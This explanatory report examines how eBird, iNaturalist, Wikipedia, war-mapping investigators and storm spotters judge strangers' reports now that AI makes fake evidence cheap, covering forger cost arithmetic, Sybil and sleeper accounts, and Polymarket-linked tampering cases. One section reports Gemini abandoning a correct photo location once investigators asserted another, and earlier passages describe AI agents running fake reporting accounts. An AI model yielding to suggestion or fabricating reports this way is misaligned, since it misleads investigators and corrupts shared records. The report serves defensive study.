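# Source reputation systems when fabricating evidence becomes nearly free

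## How a stranger's report comes to be believed

A source reputation system is the set of rules and habits a community uses to decide how far to believe strangers. Some communities compute a score for each contributor, while others rely on what experienced volunteers remember about that person. Birdwatching databases, Wikipedia, the volunteers who map war footage and the networks that pass tornado sightings to forecasters all need such a system because they receive far more than they could check in person. By July 2021, iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of wild plants and animals, held over 74 million observations from 1.7 million people (Di Cecco, Barve and colleagues, 2021, *Observing the Observers*).

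Most of these communities set their rules when a convincing false photograph took skill and hours of work. Generative AI can now make one in seconds. AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that use tools with little or no human direction at each step, can also run the accounts that submit such photographs. Whether the rules still separate true reports from false ones depends on what each community requires of contributors, which varies a good deal.

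In this report, a reporter is anyone, human or AI agent, who submits an observation, edit, image or sighting to a shared record. A reviewer is the person, usually a volunteer, who accepts, questions or rejects the submission. Reputation is what a community infers about a reporter's future reports from past ones, and standing is the rights or weight a reporter gains from that reputation, such as permission to edit protected pages. Ground truth is what happened, as established by something other than the reports being judged.

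### Four reports

Suppose a birdwatcher in Lubbock County, Texas, reports a Common Raven to eBird, the database run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. The report includes a species, a count, a place and a date, plus any notes, photographs or sound recordings. Ravens are unusual enough there that an automatic filter flags every one, and the record stays off the public maps until a volunteer reviewer has judged whether the evidence is strong enough for such a rare bird. If it isn't, the reviewer marks the record "Unconfirmed" and only the reporter can see it. On iNaturalist, a photograph with a date and place becomes "research grade" when at least two-thirds of the people who identify the species agree. Di Cecco and colleagues list studies in which scientists used the records to model where species live, track an invasive mantis in France and help assess the conservation status of a poison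 dart frog. A mistake therefore puts a wrong point on a range map and can mislead people who rely on it, usually slowly enough for a later correction to help. Contributors can earn modest rights on eBird, where anyone who submitted 100 or more complete checklists in the previous year can flag other people's photographs as misidentified. eBird picks its reviewers largely for their knowledge of local birds.

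A Wikipedia edit consists of changed text, ideally a citation to a published source, and an entry in the page's public history that links the change to an account. On most pages the edit appears immediately, and volunteers who watch recent changes later keep or undo it. Readers, journalists and the many services that copy Wikipedia's text act on what it says. An error can harm a living person. In May 2005 an anonymous editor wrote a biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler that falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and the text stayed up for about four months. An account gains standing through its age, its number of edits and, for the higher rights, other editors' judgment of its record. In principle, readers don't need to trust the editor because they can check the citation, but an invented citation can deceive any reader who doesn't look it up.

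The war video belongs to open-source investigation (often called OSINT, for open-source intelligence), which uses publicly available images, videos, maps and records to establish what happened. A mapped video involves two reporters, the person who posts the footage and the analyst who works out where it was filmed. On 4 March 2022 the Russian defence ministry published an edited video of a drone strike on a building supposedly somewhere in Donetsk Oblast, in eastern Ukraine. Jarvis and Taylor's *Struck by a Drone, Verified by Humans* traces it to the village of Starohnativka. Some groups collect such findings and put them on maps. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Introducing our Ukraine Monitoring Map* lists policymakers, journalists, and justice and accountability bodies as the audience. A misplaced pin can mislead them about who holds a town or weaken a later prosecution. The worst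 errors harm individuals. Amateurs named innocent people as the attackers after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings and a 2023 mall shooting in Allen, Texas, as three researchers from the investigative group Bellingcat recall in GIJN's *Seven Deadly Sins of Bad Open Source Research*. The reputation of the person who posts a video counts for almost nothing. Under the Centre for Information Resilience's *Methodology*, analysts check footage from an established news outlet in the same way as footage from an account with a handful of followers, by matching what the frame shows to a place and time. Analysts earn trust by showing their working. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer project, posts detailed threads, often with annotated images, as it explains in beSpacific's *GeoConfirmed*.

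A tornado report moves much faster. The Spotter Network is an American volunteer organisation that passes sightings to the National Weather Service. Its members report the type of event, their own position and the direction in which they see it. According to the National Weather Service's guide for spotters, forecasters combine this with radar to decide whether to warn, and a tornado warning may lead local officials to sound the sirens. A false report can send a town to its basements needlessly, and a missed tornado can kill people. Members must give a real name and a current phone number, and they earn the right to report by passing an online test, so new members have some standing before they build a reputation. Jans and Keen (2012), in *Enriching the Modern Day Storm Spotter Through Technology & Education Enhancements*, explain that reviewers then grade the reports. Repeated poor grades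 lead to a warning, then retraining, then removal, and a single bogus report means permanent removal. According to Wetter (2021), in *SN 2021 Spotter Network Newsletter*, the network's 78,000 members filed 3,626 reports in 2020, 198 of them of tornadoes, and reviewers made over 81,000 reviews, or about 22 for each report. But fewer than one member in twenty can have filed a report that year, so reviewers had no recent work to judge from most members.

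The four communities also differ in when they check. eBird can hold back a report of a rare bird for a week or two, and analysts can hold back a video until they have worked out where it was filmed. Wikipedia usually publishes first and corrects later. A forecaster may have only minutes to decide whether to issue a warning, and the reviewers' grades arrive after that decision.

### What a photograph adds

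In all four cases a reviewer combines how believable the claim was to begin with and how much the evidence should change that. The standard measure of how much the evidence should change it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives its new odds.

Suppose that a reviewer puts the odds that a claimed rarity is real at 1 to 50, and that half of true claims come with a clear photograph, compared with one false claim in 200. A clear photograph then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.005 = 100, which raises the odds to 2 to 1 in favour. If fabrication gets easier and one false claim in 20 comes with an equally clear photograph, the ratio drops to 10 and the odds reach only 1 to 5. If half of false claims come with one, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 50.

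A photograph loses most of its value as evidence well before fakes become the norm. The loss depends on how often false claims come with convincing pictures, which in turn depends on people's willingness to fake them as well as on the tools. One proposed remedy is a provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file showing which device made the file and how it was later edited. It is meant to make a convincing file harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one.

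### Four kinds of false reporter

A report is fabricated if its maker knows that the event did not happen as described. Many false reports are not fabricated, and people who fabricate reports have different aims.

Some reporters are mistaken but believe what they report. Sometimes the error enters after the reporter has finished. In an example from the National Weather Service, a spotter north of a town sees a tornado about five miles to the northwest, and ten minutes later, after several relays, the forecaster hears that there is a tornado in the town. AI editing is a new source of honest error. eBird's policy on AI media includes a photograph of a Grasshopper Sparrow altered by an "enhancement" tool, which removed the food from the bird's bill, invented a new lower bill and added a dark facial stripe that the species lacks. The same page reprints a figure by the ecologist Alexander Lees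 and colleagues, who asked Google's Gemini 3 to make a photograph of an Epaulet Oriole from the Brazilian Amazon "look better" and got something very close to a Red-winged Blackbird, a common North American species. The researchers state in their caption that they made the altered image themselves, so it is better read as a demonstration of what an innocent edit can do, although the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* and The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* both present it as a real false sighting by a photographer.

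The frequency of such edits is uncertain. When The Next Web reported on iNaturalist, about 1,400 of the site's more than 610 million images carried a flag for AI use, roughly 600 of them as fully generated, but that count leaves out any AI use that nobody noticed. Tony Iwane of iNaturalist told the Guardian, in a story reprinted by the Irish Examiner, that most cases were unlikely to be malicious.

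A birder who sees a rare species but fails to photograph it might generate a picture of what they saw. The report may be true, but eBird still treats a rarity record supported by such an image as falsified. It recommends a written description or a field sketch instead.

Other reporters want the credit. Mother Jones' *Two Birders Claimed a Key Record on the Same Day* describes a quarrel over who had logged 10,000 species, in which one claimant had uploaded more than 9,000 of them to a listing site within a few months. The quarrel shows how much prestige can depend on lists that other birders largely accept in good faith, though nothing in it proves the disputed claim false. Being first to post breaking news earns similar credit.

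People with money or a cause at stake care more about the content of the record than about having their own name on it. A publicist may edit a client's Wikipedia article, and a supporter of one side in a war may post old footage as new. Even weather reports can be worth money, because they help to verify high-value insurance claims after a storm (Jans and Keen). People committed to a cause are not always lying. Bellingcat researchers, writing for GIJN, warn against "cheerleading", in which investigators accept whatever suits their side, and many of those investigators presumably believe what they post.

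States have the staff to do all of this, and they can also stage the event itself. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers have slipped into Ukrainian settlements and raised flags there to mislead the people who map the front line, according to *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The videos of these flag-raisings are authentic, but the claim that Russia holds the settlements is false. More recently, Russian sources have used AI to insert soldiers into footage of places they never reached. The institute counted at least 35 suspected AI-altered videos between 1 June and 30 August 2026. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* reported that GeoConfirmed had identified what it believes was the first such fake, a soldier with a flag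 added to reconnaissance drone footage of Bilyi Kolodiaz. A Telegram channel with more than 75,000 subscribers had published it.

Penalties don't affect these groups equally. The Cornell Lab can, under its eBird community rules, permanently hide the records of anyone who submits fabricated observations, which removes them from the public rankings. That would hurt a birder who wants to be admired, but an army that loses an account can open another.

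### The argument that these schemes must fail

The case against reputation systems in their present form rests on five premises, put here as strongly as their defenders would put them.

1. Convincing evidence costs almost nothing to fabricate. By 4 March 2026 Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought that the new war in the Middle East might already have set a record for viral AI-generated images and videos in a conflict, as EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reported.

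2. Reviewers cannot tell it from real evidence. Anderson (2026), in *Synthetic Species in Practice*, documents an AI-generated mantis on iNaturalist that was far more plausible than an earlier one with impossible anatomy, and warns that such images may get past non-specialists.

3. Those who mean to abuse a good record can earn one. A sleeper account behaves well until it has enough standing to make a false report count. A hundred checklists of common birds, for instance, need not involve any birds.

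4. One operator can pose as many reporters, which is known as a Sybil attack. Where a community counts agreement, as iNaturalist does with its two-thirds rule, the operator can supply the agreement too.

5. Nothing outside the reports checks them. A bird flies off, and a video may be the only public trace of an explosion. Even after confirming where and when a blast took place, the Centre for Information Resilience notes, analysts may be unable to say how many people it killed.

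Each premise removes one defence against false reports. If the first two hold, the likelihood ratio of a photograph or citation moves towards 1, and reviewers are left to judge the source. If the third holds, the source's track record is no longer a guide, and if the fourth holds, neither is agreement among several people. If the fifth also holds, false reports stay in the record, and the accounts behind them keep their good reputations and go on to vouch for others. The conclusion follows only for a community where all five premises hold. The following sections test the premises against real cases, experiments and small calculations, starting with the cost of fabricating a report.

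## What it costs to fabricate a report, and who would bother

Convincing photographs are almost free to fabricate, but this is only partly true of reports. A forger faces four obstacles. The forger needs an image or a text, and the surrounding detail has to agree with it, including the time, place, weather, file metadata (the date and camera settings stored with a photograph) and anyone else's pictures of the same scene. The account that submits the report needs enough standing for someone to act on it. The forger also risks a penalty. Image generators have changed some of these obstacles far more than others.

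### The four costs

A still image costs between 2 and 24 cents on Google Cloud's 2026 price list, and OpenAI's *Image generation* guide estimates about 2.5 cents for one from GPT-Image-2.6. Google's cheapest rate, 2 cents for an image from Imagen 4 Fast, is the same as for its first Imagen models, but the picture is now far more convincing. Video has become much cheaper. Ten seconds without sound cost $5 with Google's older Veo 2 and 30 cents with Veo 3.1 Lite.

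Even before image generators, anyone could get a picture for free by stealing one. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, one participant counted 422 pages of flags for copyright infringement on the site and 12 pages for AI-generated images. The participant noted that the AI flag was new and that users mostly catch the obvious fakes, so the true gap is probably smaller. But a stolen photograph is easier to expose than a generated one, because a reverse image search may find the original. The participant gave Gemini two of their own photographs, a sharp one of a moth and a blurred one of a jumping spider, and asked in one sentence for a new image based on each. The results matched no existing picture, and the fake spider image had realistic blur and sensor noise.

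The detail surrounding a report has become cheaper to fabricate where it consists of facts anyone can look up. Suppose an AI agent reads 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) of weather records, maps and other people's checklists, then writes 10,000 tokens of plans and field notes. At Google's late-2026 promotional rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash, that costs about 19 cents. Twenty web searches add 28 cents once the free monthly allowance runs out, and an image adds 3 cents, for a total of about 50 cents.

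Forgers can't control some details, however much they spend. If the radar shows no storm, or twenty birders spent the morning at the same marsh and saw nothing unusual, the forger has to choose another event. Forgers often avoid this problem by starting from something real. Whoever made the Bilyi Kolodiaz fake added a soldier to genuine drone footage, so the streets and buildings already matched the map.

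A new account is cheap too. Many sites verify each account by texting a code to a phone number, and sellers rent out numbers that can receive the code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), by Cambridge researchers, tracks this trade in 197 countries. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives the researchers' average prices as 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and 12 cents for Amazon. But a number rented for one text would be little use in the Spotter Network if someone called it after a report.

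An account with an established reputation costs more than a new one. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security firm DomainTools, found a shop offering "high trust" Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. Birdwatching and Wikipedia are different from that market, but the same reasoning applies because a record takes time to build even when an agent does the work.

The penalty for fabricating a report depends on what the forger has to lose and on whether anyone can connect the report to a person. AI hasn't lowered that penalty. A forger who joined that morning has little reason to care about losing their eBird records or their place in the Spotter Network.

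### The forger's calculation

Let *p* be the chance that reviewers accept the report, *G* the forger's gain if they do, *c* the cost of making and submitting it, and *L* the loss if they catch it. Fabricating pays when

*p* × *G* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

The first three costs make up *c*, and the last term is the expected penalty. A hobbyist might value a rare bird on their list at $5, have an 80% chance of getting a fake accepted and suffer $2 worth of embarrassment if caught. Making a convincing fake by hand might take three hours, worth $45. A state might value one false advance on a war map at $100,000, have a 30% chance of getting it accepted and lose $1,000 worth of accounts and credibility when analysts expose it. Its specialists might charge $5,000 for a video that an AI model can make for $5. These values are invented except the AI costs, which follow the prices above.

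| Forger | Expected gain | Cost plus expected penalty, by hand | Cost plus expected penalty, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $4 | $45.40 | $0.90 |
| State | $30,000 | $5,700 | $705 |

AI changes the hobbyist's decision but not the state's. This supports the view that cheap fabrication mainly adds forgers with little to gain, because determined forgers could already afford it. The hobbyist is also easy to deter. At these figures, any penalty worth more than $17.50 makes the fake not worth making, and a birder surely values ten years of eBird records at more than that.

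In practice the deterrent is weaker, because many rejected reports are honest mistakes and reviewers can't punish them all. If one rejected fake in ten leads to a penalty, the penalty has to be worth $175 to have the same effect.

Even before AI, a hobbyist who only wanted another common moth on their list could copy a photograph from the web, and few reviewers run a reverse image search unless something else looks wrong. AI makes the biggest difference when there is no suitable photograph to steal, such as one of a rare bird on a recognisable local fence.

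### A thousand attempts

The claim is weaker when one operator can try many times. Suppose reviewers catch 99 of every 100 fakes, and each fake costs about 60 cents, including a new account. An accepted report then costs the operator $60 on average. At $45 of labour per fake, it would have cost $4,500. Someone who stands to gain $1,000 can now afford it, which fits the claim. But an operator who was already willing to spend $4,500 can now get 75 false reports accepted for the same money.

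The state in the table benefits in the same way. When each video cost $5,000, fabrication was worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance was at least about 6%. At $5 a video, that threshold falls to about 1%, so a review process that used to deter the state may no longer do so.

This arithmetic is based on every attempt having the same chance of acceptance, which is unlikely. The chance may fall, because a reviewer who has seen thirty generated reports of ravens from one county will look harder at the next, or rise if the reviewer gets tired. A thousand reports cost the operator about $600, and at two minutes each they take volunteers 33 hours to check.

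The war in Ukraine gives some evidence that even determined forgers are influenced by how difficult or risky fabrication is. An army can fake a flag-raising by editing a video instead of risking soldiers' lives to stage one. The Institute for the Study of War's count of suspected AI-altered videos suggests that an army already capable of deception adopted the less risky method as well. The count doesn't show how many of those videos would have existed anyway.

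### What a false report can earn

How much a forger gains depends partly on how long the false report has to last. A birder who wants a high ranking needs the record to survive years of later reviews. The same is true of iNaturalist users who pad their statistics, a motive mentioned in the forum discussion. Someone who wants attention needs the report to last only a few hours, long enough for a storm picture made as a joke to spread.

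A publicist who edits a client's Wikipedia article benefits for as long as the text stays up. A protected species on a building site can delay the project, so opponents have a reason to report one and the developer has a reason to dispute it, but the sighting may then need confirmation from a professional survey. Wartime propaganda can work within a day, even if analysts disprove it a few days later. Political demand may also affect the price of fake accounts. The Cambridge researchers studied the run-up to 61 national elections, and The Star reports that prices rise before the vote.

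A false report meant to win a bet needs to last the least time, because it only has to be in place when the bet is settled. Prediction markets let people bet on events such as elections, battles and tomorrow's temperature, and each market names a source that will decide the result. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) argues that high stakes on a single measure give people a reason to corrupt it. The stakes have grown, and by May 2026 people had bet more than $1 billion that year on military decisions and outcomes on Polymarket, one of the largest such sites, according to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026).

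### The map of Myrnohrad

The best-documented case of tampering concerns Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine that Russian forces were attacking in November 2025. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that Polymarket users had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would take the town by 15 November. Polymarket used the Institute for the Study of War's online map to decide the outcome. The rules of a sister market, *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21*, set a low bar. One intersection counted as captured if any part of it was red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control of it.

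Shortly before the market closed, someone at the institute edited the map to show the intersection under Russian control, although nothing else indicated such an advance. The bet paid out, and the few people who had bet on this unlikely outcome could have made profits of up to 33,000%. By the next morning, the map no longer showed the advance. Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town weeks later.

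The exact time of the edit is unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the apparent capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, whereas the institute dated the edit to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time. On 17 November the institute called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and said it had removed it before the next day's work began. A day later it removed the name of one of its geospatial researchers from the map's credits and from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher, but the institute did not confirm this. The motive is inferred from the timing, since the article names no bettor with a link to the institute.

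The edit took a few clicks and no AI, and no surrounding detail had to match because the bet depended on one map. Nearly all the difficulty lay in holding a trusted position with editing rights. An outsider with a perfect fake video would still have had to get it past the institute's analysts, while a person with those rights could skip them. The likely penalty was the loss of a job and a career, far more than most reporters risk, but it apparently didn't deter whoever made the edit.

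Some bettors now suspect an earlier change too. On 29 October, just before another market closed, the institute's map showed Russia in control of a railway in the city of Kupiansk, while two rival maps did not. That is weak evidence of tampering, because careful analysts often disagree about a front line and people who have lost money have a reason to suspect fraud.

The Institute for the Study of War objects to any use of its maps for betting, and so does DeepState, a Ukrainian project that runs a rival map, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* says a notice now appears on the map while the team is editing, warning readers not to treat it as final. This helps if the betting site waits for the final version, but it offers less protection against an insider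 who can change both the notice and the map.

### The thermometer at the airport

In the other prominent case, a Météo-France sensor near Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded a 4°C rise in twelve minutes on 6 April 2026, to above 22°C, while other sources gave different figures. Euronews (2026) reported that one Polymarket user made almost €30,000 by betting on a reading above 21°C when most people expected 18°C. A second spike followed on 15 April according to DL News, or 19 April according to Euronews.

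Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering after its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume. The complaint makes tampering a serious possibility, but it doesn't establish who did it or how, and the popular story that somebody used a hair dryer is only a rumour.

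If someone did heat the sensor, they didn't need a convincing image or an account with a good record at Météo-France. Readings from nearby thermometers could have exposed the false one at once, but the market reportedly used only one thermometer. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi, a rival betting site, has since arranged to verify some of its weather markets with data from The Weather Company. That should make tampering harder where the data come from several stations.

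With a gain of €30,000, a cost of €100 and an even chance of success, the scheme is unprofitable only if the expected loss when it fails is more than €29,800. Losing an account costs far less than that, so the deterrent has to come from the law. The legal risk has grown. Polymarket has referred dozens of its own traders to the US Justice Department, and a soldier faces charges over bets on the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, which turned $33,000 into more than $400,000 (Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). The soldier's case concerns betting on inside knowledge. In a tampering case, a prosecutor would still have to connect the tampered reading to a bettor. Reckmann (2026), in *Profiting from War*, notes that Polymarket asked for no proof of identity at registration and paid out in cryptocurrency, which makes winners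 hard to trace.

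## Trust in the source and trust in the evidence

People who bet on Myrnohrad on Polymarket were trusting a source, because the rules named the Institute for the Study of War as the publisher of the map that would decide the bet. An analyst who traces a drone video to a particular village is trusting evidence, because the analyst relies on what the video shows, regardless of who posted it. A source is reliable if its reports usually turn out to be true. A report is credible if it is probably true given everything else people know about the event. A source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true, since a careful birder can misidentify a distant gull and a habitual liar can film a real explosion.

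### The Admiralty code

Intelligence officers have graded a report's source and its content separately since the Second World War, when the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty code. The code, which NATO still uses, gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
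| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter should depend on the source's past reports, and the number on how well the report fits what else is known. A reliable source can therefore send an improbable report (A5), and an unreliable one can send a report that others confirm (E1). A source with no history gets an F, which means that its reliability can't be judged yet, not that it is low. Most first-time reporters on eBird or iNaturalist would get an F.

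In practice the two grades tend to match. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes an earlier US Army field exercise in which 87% of the graded reports had matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74%. Some matching is expected, since reliable sources send more true reports. But when three-quarters of reports get the same grade, officers are probably using it as a default.

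Samet tested 37 army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. In one task, the captains saw only one of a report's two grades and estimated how likely each value of the other was. Ten treated the grades as independent, as the army's manual instructed, and gave every value a one-in-six chance. The other 27 expected the grades to match. When Samet asked them directly, 24 of the 37 said they couldn't make the two judgments independently.

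The captains also estimated how likely an attack on their camp was, given a report with each combination of grades. Their average estimates were 96% for A1, 75% for E1, 38% for A5 and 14% for E5. They considered an attack about twice as likely after a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) as after an improbable report from a completely reliable one (A5).

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) found a more even balance between source and evidence. They asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, and then 175 members of the public, to rate combinations of source and information grades for accuracy, trustworthiness and other qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. The analysts rated E1 information as slightly more accurate than A5. The public showed no clear preference, and neither did the analysts when the grades were less extreme. But when rating trustworthiness, both groups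 mostly gave more weight to the source.

Mandel and some of the same colleagues had earlier found that people answer less consistently when the two grades conflict. Kelly and colleagues had participants rate the same combinations twice, and found that this result depended on the formula used to measure consistency. With their new formula, matching grades no longer produced the most consistent answers, even in the older data. Their participants saw only the codes, with no message attached, so the experiments are better evidence of how people read the grades than of how they would judge a real report.

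Because the grades overlap, an analyst can count the same reputation twice. Suppose the odds that a report is true start at 1 to 4, and the source's good record has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. If the officer who graded the report had already given it a better credibility grade because of who sent it, an analyst who counts both grades multiplies by 4 again and reaches 4 to 1, or 80%, with no new evidence.

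### The case for ignoring the source

An analyst can avoid this mistake by leaving the source out altogether. Bellingcat's researchers don't go quite that far, but they explain in an article republished by GIJN that publishing a video's original source lets anyone check the video without trusting whoever posted it. Strangers can then correct the work, which they couldn't do if they were told only that an expert was confident.

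The best argument for this approach is that people who witness important events often have no reputation and can't safely build one. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that during the Iranian government's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained anyone who had footage of the protests. Contacts inside Iran sent photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz to WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document human rights abuses. The pictures showed only the ground because anyone who raised a phone higher risked being seen. A community that insisted on a real name and a long record would not have received these photographs.

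Well-known sources can mislead people too. In 2026 the official account of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. The picture was real but the audio was AI-generated, according to EBU Spotlight.

Judging evidence by its source can also lead people to reject the truth. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and the Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but it was authentic. Researchers used satellite images to confirm where it was taken, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*. The suspicion was understandable because the Iranian state has a long record of lying about killings.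 But in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS recalls that those who dismissed images from Minab offered only impressions, such as that the lighting was too good.

### How investigators place and date a video

Another piece of evidence from Minab shows how the checks work. In early March, a video appeared of a missile hitting a building beside the school.

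Investigators usually start by saving the video and looking for its earliest copy. They take still frames from it and run a reverse image search on each. If a frame appears in a three-year-old post, the video can't show a strike from this week. Searching early helps because old clips soon crowd out new ones. The Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, written during the Israel–Iran war of June 2025, put the useful window at about 30 minutes and said it was shrinking. The first upload may also contain metadata that later copies lack, although most platforms remove it.

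Investigators next work out where the camera stood by comparing buildings, signs, road markings and the skyline with satellite images and street-level photographs. Bellingcat was the first to locate the Minab video. NPR matched details including the sign at the entrance to a clinic, and traced the camera to a housing development under construction across the street (*Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound*, 2026). The Associated Press matched a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles to satellite images of the compound (Frankel, 2026).

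Satellite images also help date an event. If a building is intact in Monday's image and in ruins in Thursday's, it was destroyed in between. Shadows narrow down the time of day, because the sun's height and direction depend on the place, date and time. A 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground when the sun is 45° above the horizon. On a given day this happens at most twice, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which. Shadows are much weaker evidence of the date, since the sun takes almost the same path on neighbouring days. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used this kind of analysis to suggest that the school was hit in the first of two waves of strikes.

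Investigators then compare the video with other recordings. Malachy Browne of the New York Times plots each one on a map and a timeline. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times' Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, he describes videos of a strike in Iran that appeared within about half an hour of each other. Locating them let him confirm that a school and the military facility beside it had been struck in the same initial wave. Investigators can also match recordings by sound. Journalists at the Minnesota Star Tribune used the noise of each gunshot to line up clips of fatal shootings by federal officers in Minneapolis, according to GIJN.

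The last question is who was responsible. Trevor Ball, a Bellingcat researcher, identified the missile in the Minab video as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was known to have in that war. Bellingcat later noted media reports that a preliminary US military investigation had also concluded that an American strike probably hit the school. None of these steps depended on knowing who had filmed the video.

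### What generated video does to these checks

A newly generated clip has no earlier copy, so a reverse image search that finds nothing is no longer strong evidence that footage is new and real. The search can still catch reposted fakes. In June 2025 the Tehran Times, an Iranian state-affiliated newspaper, posted a video of Tel Aviv in ruins. The most useful discovery about the video was its source. EDMO's *The First AI War* reports that it came from a TikTok account that regularly makes AI-generated scenes of destruction.

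Matching landmarks has held up better. In March 2026 NPR noted that AI-generated videos of the war typically lacked the details of a specific place unless it was already famous. Forgers can get around this by altering real footage, as whoever made the Bilyi Kolodiaz fake did. They can do the same with satellite images. The Tehran Times published "before" and "after" pictures of a US base that Iran had attacked. DW found that the first matched a genuine Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles, while the second was AI-generated. Authentic satellite images showed that Iran had damaged the base.

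In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, investigators at WITNESS argue that matching a video to a place makes it plausible that the event happened there, but doesn't prove that a camera recorded it. Their main example is a video that Iranian state media circulated on 15 June 2025, apparently security-camera footage of an Israeli strike in Tajrish, in northern Tehran. Several fact-checkers declared it genuine, and one investigator gave exact coordinates for two strikes. Specialists in AI detection then noticed blurred patches, and motorcycles and pedestrians that the blast seemed to affect unnaturally. Nobody disputes that the strikes happened, but the specialists and the fact-checkers disagreed about the video. A correct location wouldn't reveal whether someone had altered the number of victims or the type of weapon shown.

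Chatbots can make the problem worse when investigators use them as a shortcut. WITNESS gave Gemini a picture of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, edited to make the building look intact and falsely timestamped 15 October 2025. Gemini's answer said the shadows and street activity fitted the time shown, but missed the fire that had destroyed the building that July. Gemini also correctly located a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv, then changed its answer to Los Angeles when the investigators said they had read that it was taken there. Newer models may well do better than those WITNESS tested in late 2025, but other people can't repeat a check if the answer changes with the wording of the question. Gemini and Grok also reportedly misidentified the graves in the Minab photograph as scenes of disasters in Turkey or Indonesia.

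Bellingcat's Giancarlo Fiorella thinks that the basic methods still work but have become slower and more expensive. In a November 2025 talk, summarised in *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation*, he said that investigators increasingly have to give up on material they can't verify, which he doesn't count as evidence. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch also told the Reuters Institute that fakes slow his team down without changing how it examines possible war crimes. Commercial satellite companies have added to the delay by restricting images of the Middle East.

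Fiorella's rule keeps fakes out of the record, but it also excludes true reports that nobody can check, such as a close-up of blood on a pavement with no skyline to match. Alimardani and Rigot therefore want to help witnesses before anyone questions their footage. They recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella that let witnesses record and encrypt evidence and control the identifying data attached to it. They are partly arguing for provenance records, but they also want to protect anonymity, since witnesses may be in danger if the authorities can identify them.

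A fake can do damage before anyone exposes it. A false image of parents burying children from the Minab school spread widely, and a British member of parliament shared it, according to Full Fact. The strike was real, so the fake added nothing to the case against whoever carried it out, but it gave people who wanted to deny the deaths a fake to cite. Researchers coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Some people now imitate the methods used to check evidence, too. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines a picture that purported to be a technical "heatmap" analysis of a photograph from Iran.

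### Wikipedia's rule and invented citations

Wikipedia applies a similar principle to text. Under its verifiability policy, readers must be able to check what an article says against a reliable published source. Editors have to cite one for quotations and for anything that others have challenged or are likely to challenge. An editor's own knowledge doesn't count as a source, so a professor of medicine and a teenager who add the same sentence about a drug need the same citation. Whoever adds the sentence must show that the source supports it.

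Requiring Wikipedia editors to cite published sources doesn't remove the need to trust a source, but it moves that trust from the editor to the publisher. Editors keep a public list of their verdicts on publications whose reliability is often disputed, and in 2017 they decided that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable. They can judge a newspaper or journal by its long record, which a new account lacks.

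Language models sometimes invent references with a plausible title, author and journal. A reviewer can often catch a fake in a minute by searching for the title. In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia agreed that administrators could delete articles with clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references that don't exist, without the usual week of discussion.

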